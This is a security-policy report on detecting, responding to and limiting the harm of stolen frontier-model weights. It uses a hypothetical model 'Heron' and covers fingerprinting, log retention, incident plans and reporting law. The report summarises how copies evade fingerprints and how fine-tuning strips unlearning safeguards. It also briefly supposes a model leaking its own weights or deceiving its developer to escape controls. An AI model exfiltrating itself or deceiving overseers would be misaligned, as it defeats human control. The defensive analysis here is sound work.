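A false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough for checking one suspect but too high for a search. If a developer tested 1,000 AI services and one of them ran a stolen copy of Heron, the test would probably flag that one along with about ten innocent ones. Zhang and colleagues also count distilled models as related, so a developer can't tell from a match whether a service is running stolen weights or a distilled model. They warn against using the score as the only basis for an accusation.

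*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test much better suited to searching. Language models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model could match the order only by chance. The developer measures how well the suspect model predicts a sample of Heron's training texts and checks whether it does better on those used later in Heron's training.

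Kuditipudi and colleagues ran this test on 41 altered copies of public models. For all but six, an unrelated model would show a pattern that strong at most once in 100 million tries. At that rate, a developer could test thousands of services and expect no false alarms. The three weakest results all came from models that further training had badly damaged, so a thief who escaped detection this way would be left with a much worse model. The test also suggested that a popular research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation states.

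The developer needs a record of the order in which its model saw the training data, and it has to send the suspect model a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for one family of models and 5 million for another. They needed 256 million for a model that had been trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

Researchers have also tried to identify a model from its text alone, which could matter if someone used Heron to run social media accounts. One method looks for phrases from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another retrains the last part of the model several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text fits the real Heron better than the copies. This second method can work with a few hundred tokens, but in tests on tiny models it stopped working once the user had trained the model further on about 1% as much data as the original run.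 Its typical p-value was also around one in a thousand, so a developer that used that threshold to screen 100,000 innocent accounts would accuse about a hundred of them.

### When the thief tries to hide it

Most of these results come from copies that people had altered for ordinary reasons, whereas a thief has a motive to hide the fingerprint. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) showed that a determined host could completely evade eight of ten published schemes while keeping the model useful. Those ten did not include the three methods above, but neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their method against a thief who adapts to it.

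Stolen copies are easier to detect if the questions used to identify them stay secret. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that nearly all copies stayed detectable when the attacker knew only how the method worked in general, but an attacker who had the questions could escape detection completely. Someone who has broken into a developer's network may well have taken the questions along with the weights, so the two shouldn't be stored on the same systems.

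None of the models in these fingerprint tests had more than about 14 billion weights, so the error rates for a frontier model are unknown.

### Neither file nor answers

If the thief never shows the copy to anyone, the developer has to search its own old records. Google found Linwei Ding's first uploads this way, in network records that went back nineteen months. If Google had kept those records for only a year, it would have had no record of the first seven months of uploads, and if it had kept them for six months, it would have missed everything Ding sent to the first account.

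Heron's developer should keep logs going back to the day it first stored the weights, for as long as it relies on the safety case, because that case depends on nobody ever having taken a copy. The 14-day median dwell time is a poor guide to how long to keep them, because the intruders who matter here stay hidden for much longer. The logs can be limited to who opened the weights and how much data left the machines holding them, which takes up little space. An intruder may try to edit these records, so the developer should store them where the administrators of those machines can't change them.

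The records from inference verification are also worth keeping. The monitors described earlier missed some slow leaks, but a better test might catch them later if the developer still has the old answers, their seeds and the matching version of the model. A service that outputs a terabyte of text a day could keep a 1% sample for a year in under four terabytes. Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle than storage, since the developer may have promised customers that it would delete their conversations.

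Rechecking old logs is one of the few ways to lower the estimated chance of an old theft. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, 975 had a quiet year, and 25 of those had lost their weights without knowing. If a fresh search of the logs exposed 15 of the 25 thefts, 960 developers would have found nothing, and 10 of them would still have missed a theft. For a developer whose search finds nothing, the chance of a missed theft therefore falls from 2.6% to about 1%. The 15 is invented, and a developer would have to measure its own figure by planting traces of old thefts and testing whether its investigators find them.

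Investigators search better when a tip gives them something specific to look for. Outside leads prompted both Google's second look at Ding and Anthropic's discovery of the contractors misusing its models. Nasery and colleagues recount that in 2024 the developers of Llama3-V withdrew it after members of the public compared its answers with those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the developers had built on without giving credit. That wasn't a theft of secret weights, but it shows that outsiders will investigate a suspected copy for free if they can use the model.

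### What governments may know

An intelligence agency might learn of a theft from an informant, an intercepted message or by breaking into the thief's systems. A developer cannot lawfully collect most of this intelligence itself, and the agency may not want to share it because warning the developer can reveal the source.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, set out an agenda for the field based on the views of more than 20 experts. The experts ranked better sharing of threats and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI. The agenda notes that model theft still lacks clear pathways for detection and attribution, and it makes several proposals that bear on this:

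- A sharing centre for AI companies, like the ones that banks and energy firms already have, where members report incidents and near misses under agreed rules on secrecy.
- A regular two-way exchange with government, in which agencies remove sensitive details from a warning or share different amounts with different recipients.
- Security clearances for some laboratory staff and buildings, so that companies can receive classified intelligence about threats.
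- Legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and rules to keep the sharing from breaking competition law.

These are proposals, and the ranking is expert opinion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already coordinates some of the leading companies, but Gekker and colleagues find gaps in its membership and in how deeply it covers security.

Even a warning with few details could be very useful to a developer with good logs. "Check what left your Oregon site in March" reveals little about the source, and the developer could use its logs to confirm the theft. If it had deleted the March logs, it couldn't test the suspicion. Similarly, when one laboratory discovers how an intruder got in and tells other companies, they can search their own records for the same method.

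In a safety case, a developer can't really quantify the chance that a friendly agency will tell it about a theft. It can stage a theft to test its alarms, but it can't measure how often such an agency learns of a foreign theft, or how often the agency would pass that information on.

### What each route can establish

| Evidence | Did a theft happen? | When? | From where? | By whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
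| Watermark in a suspect file | Yes, if the code survives | Within the period that the code covers | The site or partner in the code | No, unless each person had a separately marked copy |
| Shared-origin test on a file | Yes, and it rules out distillation | Only that it was after that version existed | No | No |
| Planted fingerprint in answers | Probably | Only if the developer changes the code over time | Only if each site has its own code | Only who runs the service |
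| Natural fingerprint or training-order test | Suggests it, but distillation may also explain a match | No | No | Only who runs the service |
| Old logs | Yes, if they recorded the transfer | Often to the minute | Often the exact machine | An account, which the thief may have hijacked |
| Tip or intelligence | Gives a reason to look | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often the best chance of a name |

Even a perfect match doesn't identify the thief, because whoever holds the stolen file or runs the service may have bought the copy from someone else. If the developer shares the model with partners, the copy could also have come from a partner that violated its contract rather than from a break-in.

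### Why the careful thief stays hidden

A state could copy Heron and run it in a closed building for its own hackers and scientists. If it never posted the file, the developer would have no copy to check for a watermark. Outsiders would have no access to the model either, so nobody could identify it by asking it 40 unusual questions. The cyberattacks and research results that came out of the building might not contain enough of Heron's text to test. The developer could then rely only on its logs, a defector or a friendly intelligence agency.

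In the earlier example, 130 of 10,000 imaginary developers lost their weights without an alarm, 40 to criminals and clumsy insiders and 90 to skilled spies. Suppose the developers search download sites and query every suspicious service, and this exposes half of the 40 thefts but none of the 90. The chance that a developer with no sign of theft has lost its weights falls only from 1.35% to about 1.14%, and spies account for 82% of the remaining hidden thefts.

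## What should a developer do when it suspects a theft, and what does the law require?

Companies usually respond to a security incident by containing the damage, removing the intruder and restoring the affected systems. These steps only partly work for stolen weights. Heron's developer can stop an unfinished theft and remove the intruder before Heron 2 arrives, but once the weights have been copied, it can't become their only holder again.

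OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central containment system the company has built, which tracks model workloads across its research infrastructure and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The output also stops if the system itself goes down. This could be valuable if a model tried to leak its own weights during training, but it only works on jobs that OpenAI has connected to it, so it can't stop a stolen copy running in a thief's data centre. The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

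Other standard measures have the same limit. Tech Policy Press (2024) described responses to AI incidents from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A developer can block users, limit how often they query the model, disable features, restrict how customers may use the model, or shut it down. According to the article, these measures do little or nothing once the weights are public, and the same is true of a stolen copy.

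### What published guidance leaves out

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, contains much that Heron's developer could use. It makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while engineers do the technical work. It advises responders to make forensic copies before they contain an attack and to hold practice exercises every quarter.

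The framework's recovery advice fits theft less well. The main remedies are to go back to a safe version of the model or retrain it, which makes sense if an attacker has damaged the model, but a thief leaves it undamaged. The framework lists stolen weights as a type of incident, but its example is someone reverse engineering a chatbot to replicate the chatbot's behaviour, which is closer to distillation. It also suggests writing a playbook (a prepared set of steps for one kind of incident) for model exfiltration, but its six sample playbooks cover other attacks, such as poisoned training data and malicious prompts. The closest one deals with stolen cloud credentials, which an intruder might use to reach the weights.

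Gekker and colleagues also identify this gap in their July 2026 agenda, which places model theft among the incidents that fall "largely outside existing frameworks". Their experts ranked response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, a score that weighs importance against the effort needed and the work already being done. Playbooks didn't make the top ten for importance alone, so they probably ranked third because they take fairly little effort and little work is being done on them. The agenda recommends exercises that simulate a model theft, partly to find out who has the authority to take disruptive action. Its suggested actions for AI companies include isolating servers, revoking access and freezing fine-tuning, none of which would affect a stolen copy held elsewhere.

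Leading developers have published little about what they would do if someone stole their weights. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report mentions shutting down a stolen copy that circulates openly, but that does not help when the thief keeps the copy private.

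OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers to separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. It outlines how staff assess, investigate and report a problem, but gives no steps specific to stolen weights. The full plans may well contain such steps, and publishing every step could help an intruder. But a developer could safely publish who can suspend a safety case and what would lead them to do so.

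### A plan for three situations

The right response depends on whether the developer catches a theft under way, suspects that one happened in the past, or confirms that someone else has a copy of the weights.

Suspending a safety case means that nobody may use it to justify a new decision, such as a wider release, until the developer has reviewed it. Withdrawing it means that the developer no longer stands by the argument. For Heron, a sensible plan might look like this:

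| | Theft under way | Suspected past theft | Confirmed theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The security lead on duty, without asking anyone first | The incident commander and the person responsible for the safety case | Senior leadership, which informs the board |
| **Evidence to keep** | Memory, software and traffic records from the affected machines | All old access and traffic records, with routine deletion switched off | The same records, plus any recovered copy and a log of who has handled it |
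| **What to pause** | Outgoing traffic from those machines and all large transfers of weights | Wider access to Heron, and moving new models onto the same systems | Training or storing Heron 2 on those systems until the intruder is out |
| **Who to tell** | The incident team and any hosting partner involved | Also a government security contact and whoever reviewed the safety case | Also regulators, other developers and the defenders most at risk, then the public |
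| **Safety case** | Suspend it, unless the developer can show that no usable copy got out | Suspend it once the probability of theft passes a limit set in advance | Withdraw it |

The Coalition's advice to copy evidence before containing an attack is risky while the weights are still being transferred out. The developer can mostly avoid choosing between stopping the theft and preserving evidence by cutting the outgoing connection but leaving the machine on, which preserves the contents of its memory.

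An egress limit also gives the developer time to preserve evidence. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could take at most about 0.4 gigabytes of Heron's one-terabyte file while the developer spends an hour copying evidence. Without a cap, the thief could take the whole file in 80 seconds.

The person on duty needs the power to disconnect machines. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That process is reasonable for deciding on a release but far too slow for an emergency.

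The developer should also make it easier to suspend a safety case than to reinstate it, because an executive with a launch next week has a reason to believe that an alarm is false. One named person could suspend the safety case, but reinstating it would require the agreement of everyone who originally approved it.

The table doesn't include pausing Heron's public service, because that wouldn't stop a thief from using the stolen weights. However, the developer should stop any servers that the intruder might still control. If the thief also took the filters, the developer may have to restrict access until it has replaced them.

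A developer that suspects a theft should probably warn the government and the most exposed defenders privately within days, and tell the public once the intruder is out of its systems. An early announcement may prompt the intruder to delete traces, but waiting leaves defenders unprepared. The response team also needs a way to communicate outside the company's email, which the intruder may be reading.

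If the developer has found no evidence of theft, the first notice should also say whether it has finished looking. Fireworks told customers it had no sign of access to their models, and had to correct this a month later.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

Most alarms won't settle whether a theft happened. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a graded response to flags from inference verification, starting with slowing down accounts and isolating machines. Staff can also talk to the affected users, who may have an innocent explanation. If linked flags appear on separate systems, the developer escalates to a full incident.

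A graded response to a suspected theft works well for machines and accounts, but a safety case either supports a decision or doesn't, so the developer needs a rule for when to stop relying on it.

One rule follows from the safety case's own objective. Let $R_{\max}$ be the highest yearly risk of catastrophe that the case allows, $R_{\text{served}}$ the risk from customers, and $R_{\text{stolen}}$ the extra risk if someone holds a stolen copy. Let $q$ be the current probability that someone does. The case meets its objective only while

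$$R_{\text{served}} + q\,R_{\text{stolen}} \le R_{\max}$$

which gives the highest tolerable probability of theft:

$$q^* = \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\text{served}}}{R_{\text{stolen}}}$$

Suppose the ceiling is 10 in 100,000, customers account for 4 in 100,000, and a stolen copy would add 300 in 100,000. Then $q^*$ is $6/300$, or 2%. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate $R_{\text{stolen}}$. But $q^*$ will be low for any model that is much more dangerous without its filters, so the developer can't wait to act until a theft is more likely than not.

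Suppose that 100 of 10,000 developers have had their weights stolen, and that an alarm goes off in half of the theft cases and in 2.5% of the others. That gives 50 real alarms and about 248 false ones, so the chance of a theft after an alarm is about 17%. The alarm is probably false, but the developer should still suspend the safety case, because it holds only if the chance of a theft is no more than 2%.

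If all the developers followed this rule, five out of six suspensions would turn out to be unnecessary. But only about 3% of developers would have a suspension in a given year, and their customers would mostly keep their service. The main drawback is a delayed launch. If all the developers waited for proof instead, 50 of them would keep approving new decisions on a false premise, including decisions to put new models within the thief's reach.

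This reasoning doesn't justify suspending the case after every alarm. If the alarm went off half the time whether or not a theft had occurred, the probability of theft would stay at 1% after an alarm, and the developer should replace the alarm. Constant suspensions would also teach staff to ignore them.

The same limit determines how thorough an investigation must be before the developer can reinstate the case. If investigators who would detect nine out of ten thefts find no evidence of one, the probability of theft falls from 17% to just under 2%, which is barely low enough. If they would detect only half, it falls to about 9%, and the case has to stay suspended.

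A suspect's innocent explanation is weaker evidence than a search. Google learned of Linwei Ding's earlier uploads from its own records, not from his signed statement. A suspension also shouldn't end just because time has passed. If the records that could show whether the weights were stolen no longer exist, the developer needs a new argument that doesn't depend on the weights being secure.

A safety case can also fail under this rule before any alarm goes off. In an earlier example, a developer's alarms caught half of all thefts, and after a year without alarms there was a 2.6% chance that a theft had gone undetected. With a limit of 2%, that developer shouldn't have approved the safety case.

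OpenAI has published something fairly close to a suspension rule. When it accepts a model's risks, it records foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. For models under the EU's AI Act, it will update its report on the model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". This is a good standard because it doesn't require certainty. But OpenAI updates the report after completing a new risk assessment, and its framework doesn't specify what happens to decisions in the meantime. The framework's examples include "a serious incident" but don't mention theft.

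Suspending a safety case could also affect training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that documentation assumes the weights are secure, a developer that seriously suspects theft should pause the run as well.

### The first week

Suppose Heron's developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day on the servers that answer customers, and checks a sample of their answers. The first week of an incident might go like this:

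| Time | What the developer learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Many answers from one server don't match the trusted re-runs | The security lead cuts the server's outgoing connection, leaves it switched on and stops all deletion of records |
| Monday, 11:00 | Ordinary computing noise can't explain the differences | The developer suspends the safety case and stops moving Heron 2 onto the same systems, while other servers keep answering customers |
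| Tuesday | The mismatches go back 12 days, and the intruder used an engineer's password | It cancels the password, warns the hosting partner and a government contact, and treats a theft as reasonably likely |
| Wednesday | Someone used the same password on a development machine last month | It searches the older records for that machine |
| Friday | The development machine sent a full copy of Heron to outside storage three weeks before the alarm | It withdraws the safety case, informs the board and warns other developers |
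| Sunday | The investigation is still going on | It sends its first report to the EU's AI Office |

By Tuesday the developer still couldn't rule out that the thief had a usable copy of Heron. At most 120 gigabytes could have left through the capped server in 12 days, less than an eighth of the file, but a copy compressed as far as in Brown and colleagues' example would take up only about 31 gigabytes.

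The slow leak was less serious than an earlier theft. The intruder already had Heron and had come back for an updated version. The team did well on Monday, but if it had stopped there, it could have recorded the incident as a prevented theft. It found the completed theft only because it searched for other uses of the password, checked a machine that the cap didn't cover, and still had the records.

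By Friday the developer knows that Claim 1 is false. It can still make a narrower argument about its own customers if it runs new tests of the filters. Any broader claim has to account for the stolen copy, including whatever limits the harm the thief can do with it.

### What the developer must report

California, the EU and New York treat this theft quite differently:

| | Does a theft count if nobody is hurt? | Deadline | When the clock starts |
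|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Generally not | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Apparently not | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred |

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Exfiltration of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer in the timeline therefore doesn't have to report the theft to California on Friday, even though it knows that someone has an unfiltered copy of a model that could help make a biological weapon.

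The law has a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a plain reading, a theft that hasn't hurt anyone usually isn't a critical safety incident yet, so the deadline doesn't apply.

A theft could still become reportable if it led to harm from a "catastrophic risk". This includes more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident, such as a cyberattack that the stolen model carried out without meaningful human oversight. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can also be reportable, even without any injury, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California might therefore require a report if Heron escaped by deceiving its developer, but not if a spy copied it.

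The EU's Code of Practice is much stricter about theft. It explicitly counts exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. It also covers cases where the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. In the timeline, the developer has that level of suspicion by Tuesday, so a cautious developer would count five days from then and report by Sunday. A stricter regulator might count from Monday.

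In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill covered theft of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. The amended version appears to adopt California's condition that someone has died or been hurt. If so, New York's shorter deadline makes little difference when a theft has not yet led to death or injury.

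Other laws may apply if the intruder took more than weights. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that every US state has its own breach notification law and that the EU has strict deadlines for reporting breaches of personal data. If the thief also copied customers' conversations, the developer might have to report that loss before, or instead of, the loss of the model.

### Can a duty begin before the developer knows?

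Suppose someone steals Heron in March, uses it in an attack that injures people in June, and the developer first connects the attack to a stolen copy in October. California's definition of a critical safety incident is met in June, but the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident in October. The EU's five days also depend on when the developer becomes aware, and New York's 72 hours on when it makes its determination. If the developer never makes the connection, none of these deadlines starts.

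In California, members of the public can also report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. An outsider who recognised Heron's work in the June attack could alert the state before the developer knew of the theft. The law requires the office to review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

Some duties apply before anyone discovers a theft. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Signatories of the EU code must keep their security adequate throughout a model's life. A developer could break either duty without knowing it had lost its weights, for example by failing to run the monitoring it promised.

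SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that publishes a safety case after an undetected theft is making a false statement, but the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. That seems fair to a developer with good evidence for its security. A developer that repeated the statement on Tuesday of the timeline, after finding 12 days of suspicious traffic, would find the exemption much harder to claim.

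Developers have to report only the incidents they discover, so the duty is weakest for those with the worst detection. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but it does not set a minimum probability of detecting one. A company with poor detection could follow its published framework for years, report nothing and stay within the law while someone else ran a stolen copy of its model.

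## Does anything limit the harm once a copy is stolen?

If someone copied Heron's weights in March and nobody noticed, the developer has no reason to warn anyone, go to court or ask a government for help. Only measures that work without anyone knowing about the theft can reduce the harm, and they have to be in place before it happens.

The table sorts the main measures this way. The last two columns are rough judgements about two kinds of thief: a criminal group that rents its computers and a state with its own data centres.

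| Measure | Works if nobody knows of the theft? | Who acts, and how fast | Against a criminal group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights that only approved chips can decrypt | Yes | Developer and cloud hosts, before the theft | Strong | Moderate, since a state may be able to attack the chips |
| Secure weight module (a proposed tamper-resistant device) | Yes | Chip designers, in several years | Strong, if it works | Strong, if it works |
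| Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data | Yes | Developer, before training | Moderate for biology, unproven for hacking | Weak, since a state has its own experts and data |
| Unlearning, and safeguards trained to resist removal | Yes | Developer, before the theft | Weak | Very weak |
| Chip controls | Yes, but they only limit scale | Governments, over months or years | Weak | Moderate if the state is short of chips |
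| Public preparedness | Yes | Governments and industry, over years | Moderate | Moderate |
| Early access for defenders | Only if the developer gives it anyway | Developer, in days, but repairs take months | Moderate | Moderate |
| Warnings to defenders | No | Developer and government, in days, but repairs take months | Moderate | Moderate |
| Legal action | No | Police and courts, often over years | Moderate, if the group is within reach | Very weak |
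| Sanctions and threats of retaliation | Mostly no | Governments, over months or years | Weak | Uncertain |

### Weights that a thief can't read

Encryption is the only measure available today that can make a stolen file useless. A thief who copies encrypted weights without the key can't run the model. The secure-weights premise then stays true, because no unauthorised person has a usable copy.

Encrypting files in storage isn't enough, because a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder on that server can then read them. Confidential computing closes much of this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. For Heron, it would work roughly like this:

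1. The developer stores and moves Heron's weights only in encrypted form.
2. When a server starts up, its chips produce a signed report of the hardware and software they are running.
3. A separate key service checks the report, and releases the decryption key only if everything matches an approved list.
4. The chips decrypt the weights inside the protected area and run Heron there. The server's operating system and the cloud company's staff see only encrypted data.

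RAND recommended this approach in 2024, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Speed is no longer much of an objection, since *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after some changes to software and settings, protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the servers that handle customer requests, according to Gekker and colleagues.

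It's less clear how well the weights are protected while the chip is using them. The Blackwell benchmark describes them as encrypted in the chip's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) describes them as unencrypted there, on both Blackwell and the older Hopper chips, and protected only by access rules that stop other programs from reading them. Its account is a bit more convincing because it explains that encrypting this memory would slow down every step of the model's work. The difference could matter a lot if a state has an agent inside the data centre who can attack the chip physically, but it hardly matters against a criminal working remotely, because the access rules still apply.

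Gekker and colleagues also doubt that confidential computing can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. Even an advanced setup depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. Small risks add up quickly across that many components. To use invented numbers, if each of 30 components had an independent 1% chance per year of a flaw that the attacker can use, the chance of at least one such flaw in a given year would be $1-0.99^{30}$, or about 26%.

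Encryption also has to cover every copy of the weights. Most current work concerns the servers that answer customers, but researchers also need the weights for training and experiments. In the earlier first-week example, the intruder took Heron from a development machine, so encrypting the weights on the customer servers would not have helped. An insider who can change the approved list could also make the key service release the key to the wrong software.

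The developer can limit the damage by changing encryption keys often. If it re-encrypts Heron every month and destroys the old key, someone who stole the encrypted file in March must also steal the matching key before the next change. After that, the March file is useless unless the thief can break the encryption. This works whether or not anyone noticed the theft, but it can't help if the thief has already decrypted the file. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) makes the same point about models on phones and other devices, where a developer can cut off future keys and updates but can't recall weights already extracted.

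All of this depends on cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography in December, but these don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. A thief can store an encrypted file for years in the hope that someone finds such a weakness, but free models may well have overtaken Heron by then.

### Tying a model to its hardware

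Some researchers have tried to make models that work properly only on one device. In one design, HPNN, the model gives correct answers only with a secret key held by the device. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* recounts that later researchers recovered information about the key without reading it from the device. This kind of lock may therefore not stop a skilled thief.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more recent attempt by the company OPAQUE. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it's too early to say how well the standard works.

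A more extreme option is to build the weights permanently into a chip's transistors, so the chip holds no file to copy. But the developer would still need an ordinary file to train the model and design the chip, and a thief could steal that.

Homomorphic encryption would be better in principle, because it lets a computer run a model without ever decrypting it. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods can only handle models with tens of millions of weights. If each of Heron's weights takes up one byte, Heron has a trillion weights, tens of thousands of times more than these methods can handle.

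The most ambitious serious proposal is the secure weight module, which Gekker and colleagues describe as a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the model's computing. It would have no operating system for an intruder to take over, and it would accept only a few kinds of command, such as a request for an answer. One part of the chip would hold the weights, another would hold the customer's request and the answer, and fixed connections between them would stop the weights from leaking out. If someone tried to open the device, it would erase its contents.

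A module like this would be much simpler than an ordinary AI chip and its software, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that some of its protections work. It could also let a developer run Heron in a partner's data centre without having to trust the partner's staff.

The module doesn't exist yet. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance good enough to stop a state will take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to take several years. The module also wouldn't stop distillation. For Heron, it is a reason to hope that a later model will be safer, but it can't help with a theft in 2026.

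### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

If the thief does get a usable copy, the next best protection is for the model to know less about the dangerous subject, which a developer can try to achieve by filtering the training data. For Heron, that would mean removing the texts from which it learned how to help with biological weapons.

Filtering has shown promising results for biology. Casper and colleagues review two research efforts from 2025 in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. In one of these, by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtered models have resisted relearning the filtered subject through thousands of steps of further training on it, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. That is far better than anything researchers have achieved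 by removing knowledge after training.

Wallace and colleagues, however, found that filtering was ineffective when applied to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They tested a different filter on a different model, so this doesn't refute the earlier results, but it suggests that success depends on details developers seldom publish, such as how much data they removed.

Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow topics, or for attitudes such as a willingness to refuse harmful requests. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because knowing how to defend a computer system involves knowing a lot about how to attack one. A developer mainly worried about cyberattacks therefore can't count on it.

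Even a successful filter leaves a serious gap, because a thief can give the stolen model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them if the user supplied a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. This probably helps an expert more than a novice, who may not know which papers to look for, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

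So filtering should help most against a criminal group with no biologists. A state can hire biologists, buy or produce the missing data, and train the model on it. It might also have less use for Heron's knowledge.

Heron's developer also can't add this protection now. Filtering has to happen before training, so the developer would have to train a new model, and any copy of the old Heron would keep its knowledge. The developer might learn only at the end of a long and expensive run that the filtering had failed. A larger model might still acquire the filtered knowledge, since models can sometimes infer facts that no single training document contains.

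### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning would be more convenient, because a developer could apply it to a model it has already trained. Developers usually train the model further to make it less likely to give certain answers, while keeping its performance on everything else. But the model tends to keep the ability to give those answers even after it stops giving them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* called real removal technically "elusive" in April 2025.

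Researchers who invent a new method often report that it survives hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test these methods, the best survive only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and many fail within dozens. These counts aren't directly comparable, because one step can use several examples. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

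The number of training steps may not be the right measure. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps can take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Training a model as big as Heron would cost more, but a thief who has found the chips to run a frontier model is unlikely to be deterred by the price. Finding suitable training data might be harder, though nobody has shown how much of an obstacle that is.

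One reason unlearning can fail is that a model that looks safe afterwards can still learn the forbidden subject from new training. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had never seen certain facts about 20 authors. They used four facts per author to train the model to avoid the subject, then trained it on eight different facts about each author and measured how readily it could reproduce them. The new training raised the score from 0.032 to 0.257 with a popular unlearning method called RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another, NPO.

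Li and colleagues therefore try to block the learning itself. They first train a disposable copy of the model on some of the forbidden material and record which units respond most. They then push those units in the real model into a state where further training barely changes them. In tests on several model families, their method resisted new training better than older methods.

The inventors ran these tests themselves, though, and the history of this field is a good reason to wait for independent tests. In a preliminary experiment, completely blocking changes in the most sensitive 10% of units reduced what the model learned by only about 24%, which suggests that a model can learn the same thing in more than one way.

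Another idea is to teach the model false beliefs about dangerous procedures, so that it gives confident but wrong answers. This could waste a lot of a thief's time, especially if the thief had no way to check the answers. But Casper and colleagues report that the false beliefs don't carry over reliably to differently worded questions and can distort what the model believes about related subjects. A developer would also have to be comfortable selling a model it had deliberately misinformed.

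For now, unlearning and removal-resistant safeguards might delay a careless criminal by a few hours or days. Heron's developer shouldn't expect them to stop a state, or anyone else with the skill to steal the weights.

### What chip controls can and can't limit

A thief needs chips to run the model, and governments can limit the harm by restricting who gets them. These restrictions work even if nobody detects the theft, because the thief has the same trouble getting chips either way.

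The newest example is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could already get around limits on importing advanced chips by renting them abroad. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing this computing power have 90 days to get a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

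The rule's stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed, or about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 could hold Heron's one terabyte of weights with some room to spare. A customer could therefore run about 47 copies of Heron at once and stay below the limit, and each copy could handle many requests at the same time.

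This estimate is rough, and it doesn't mean the rule is badly designed for its own purpose. But a biological-weapons project might need only one copy. A criminal group could rent 16 chips almost anywhere, and the rule's customer checks focus on who owns or controls the customer, so a group based elsewhere might not attract attention. A copy compressed to 31 gigabytes would fit on a single H100, although it might have lost much of its ability.

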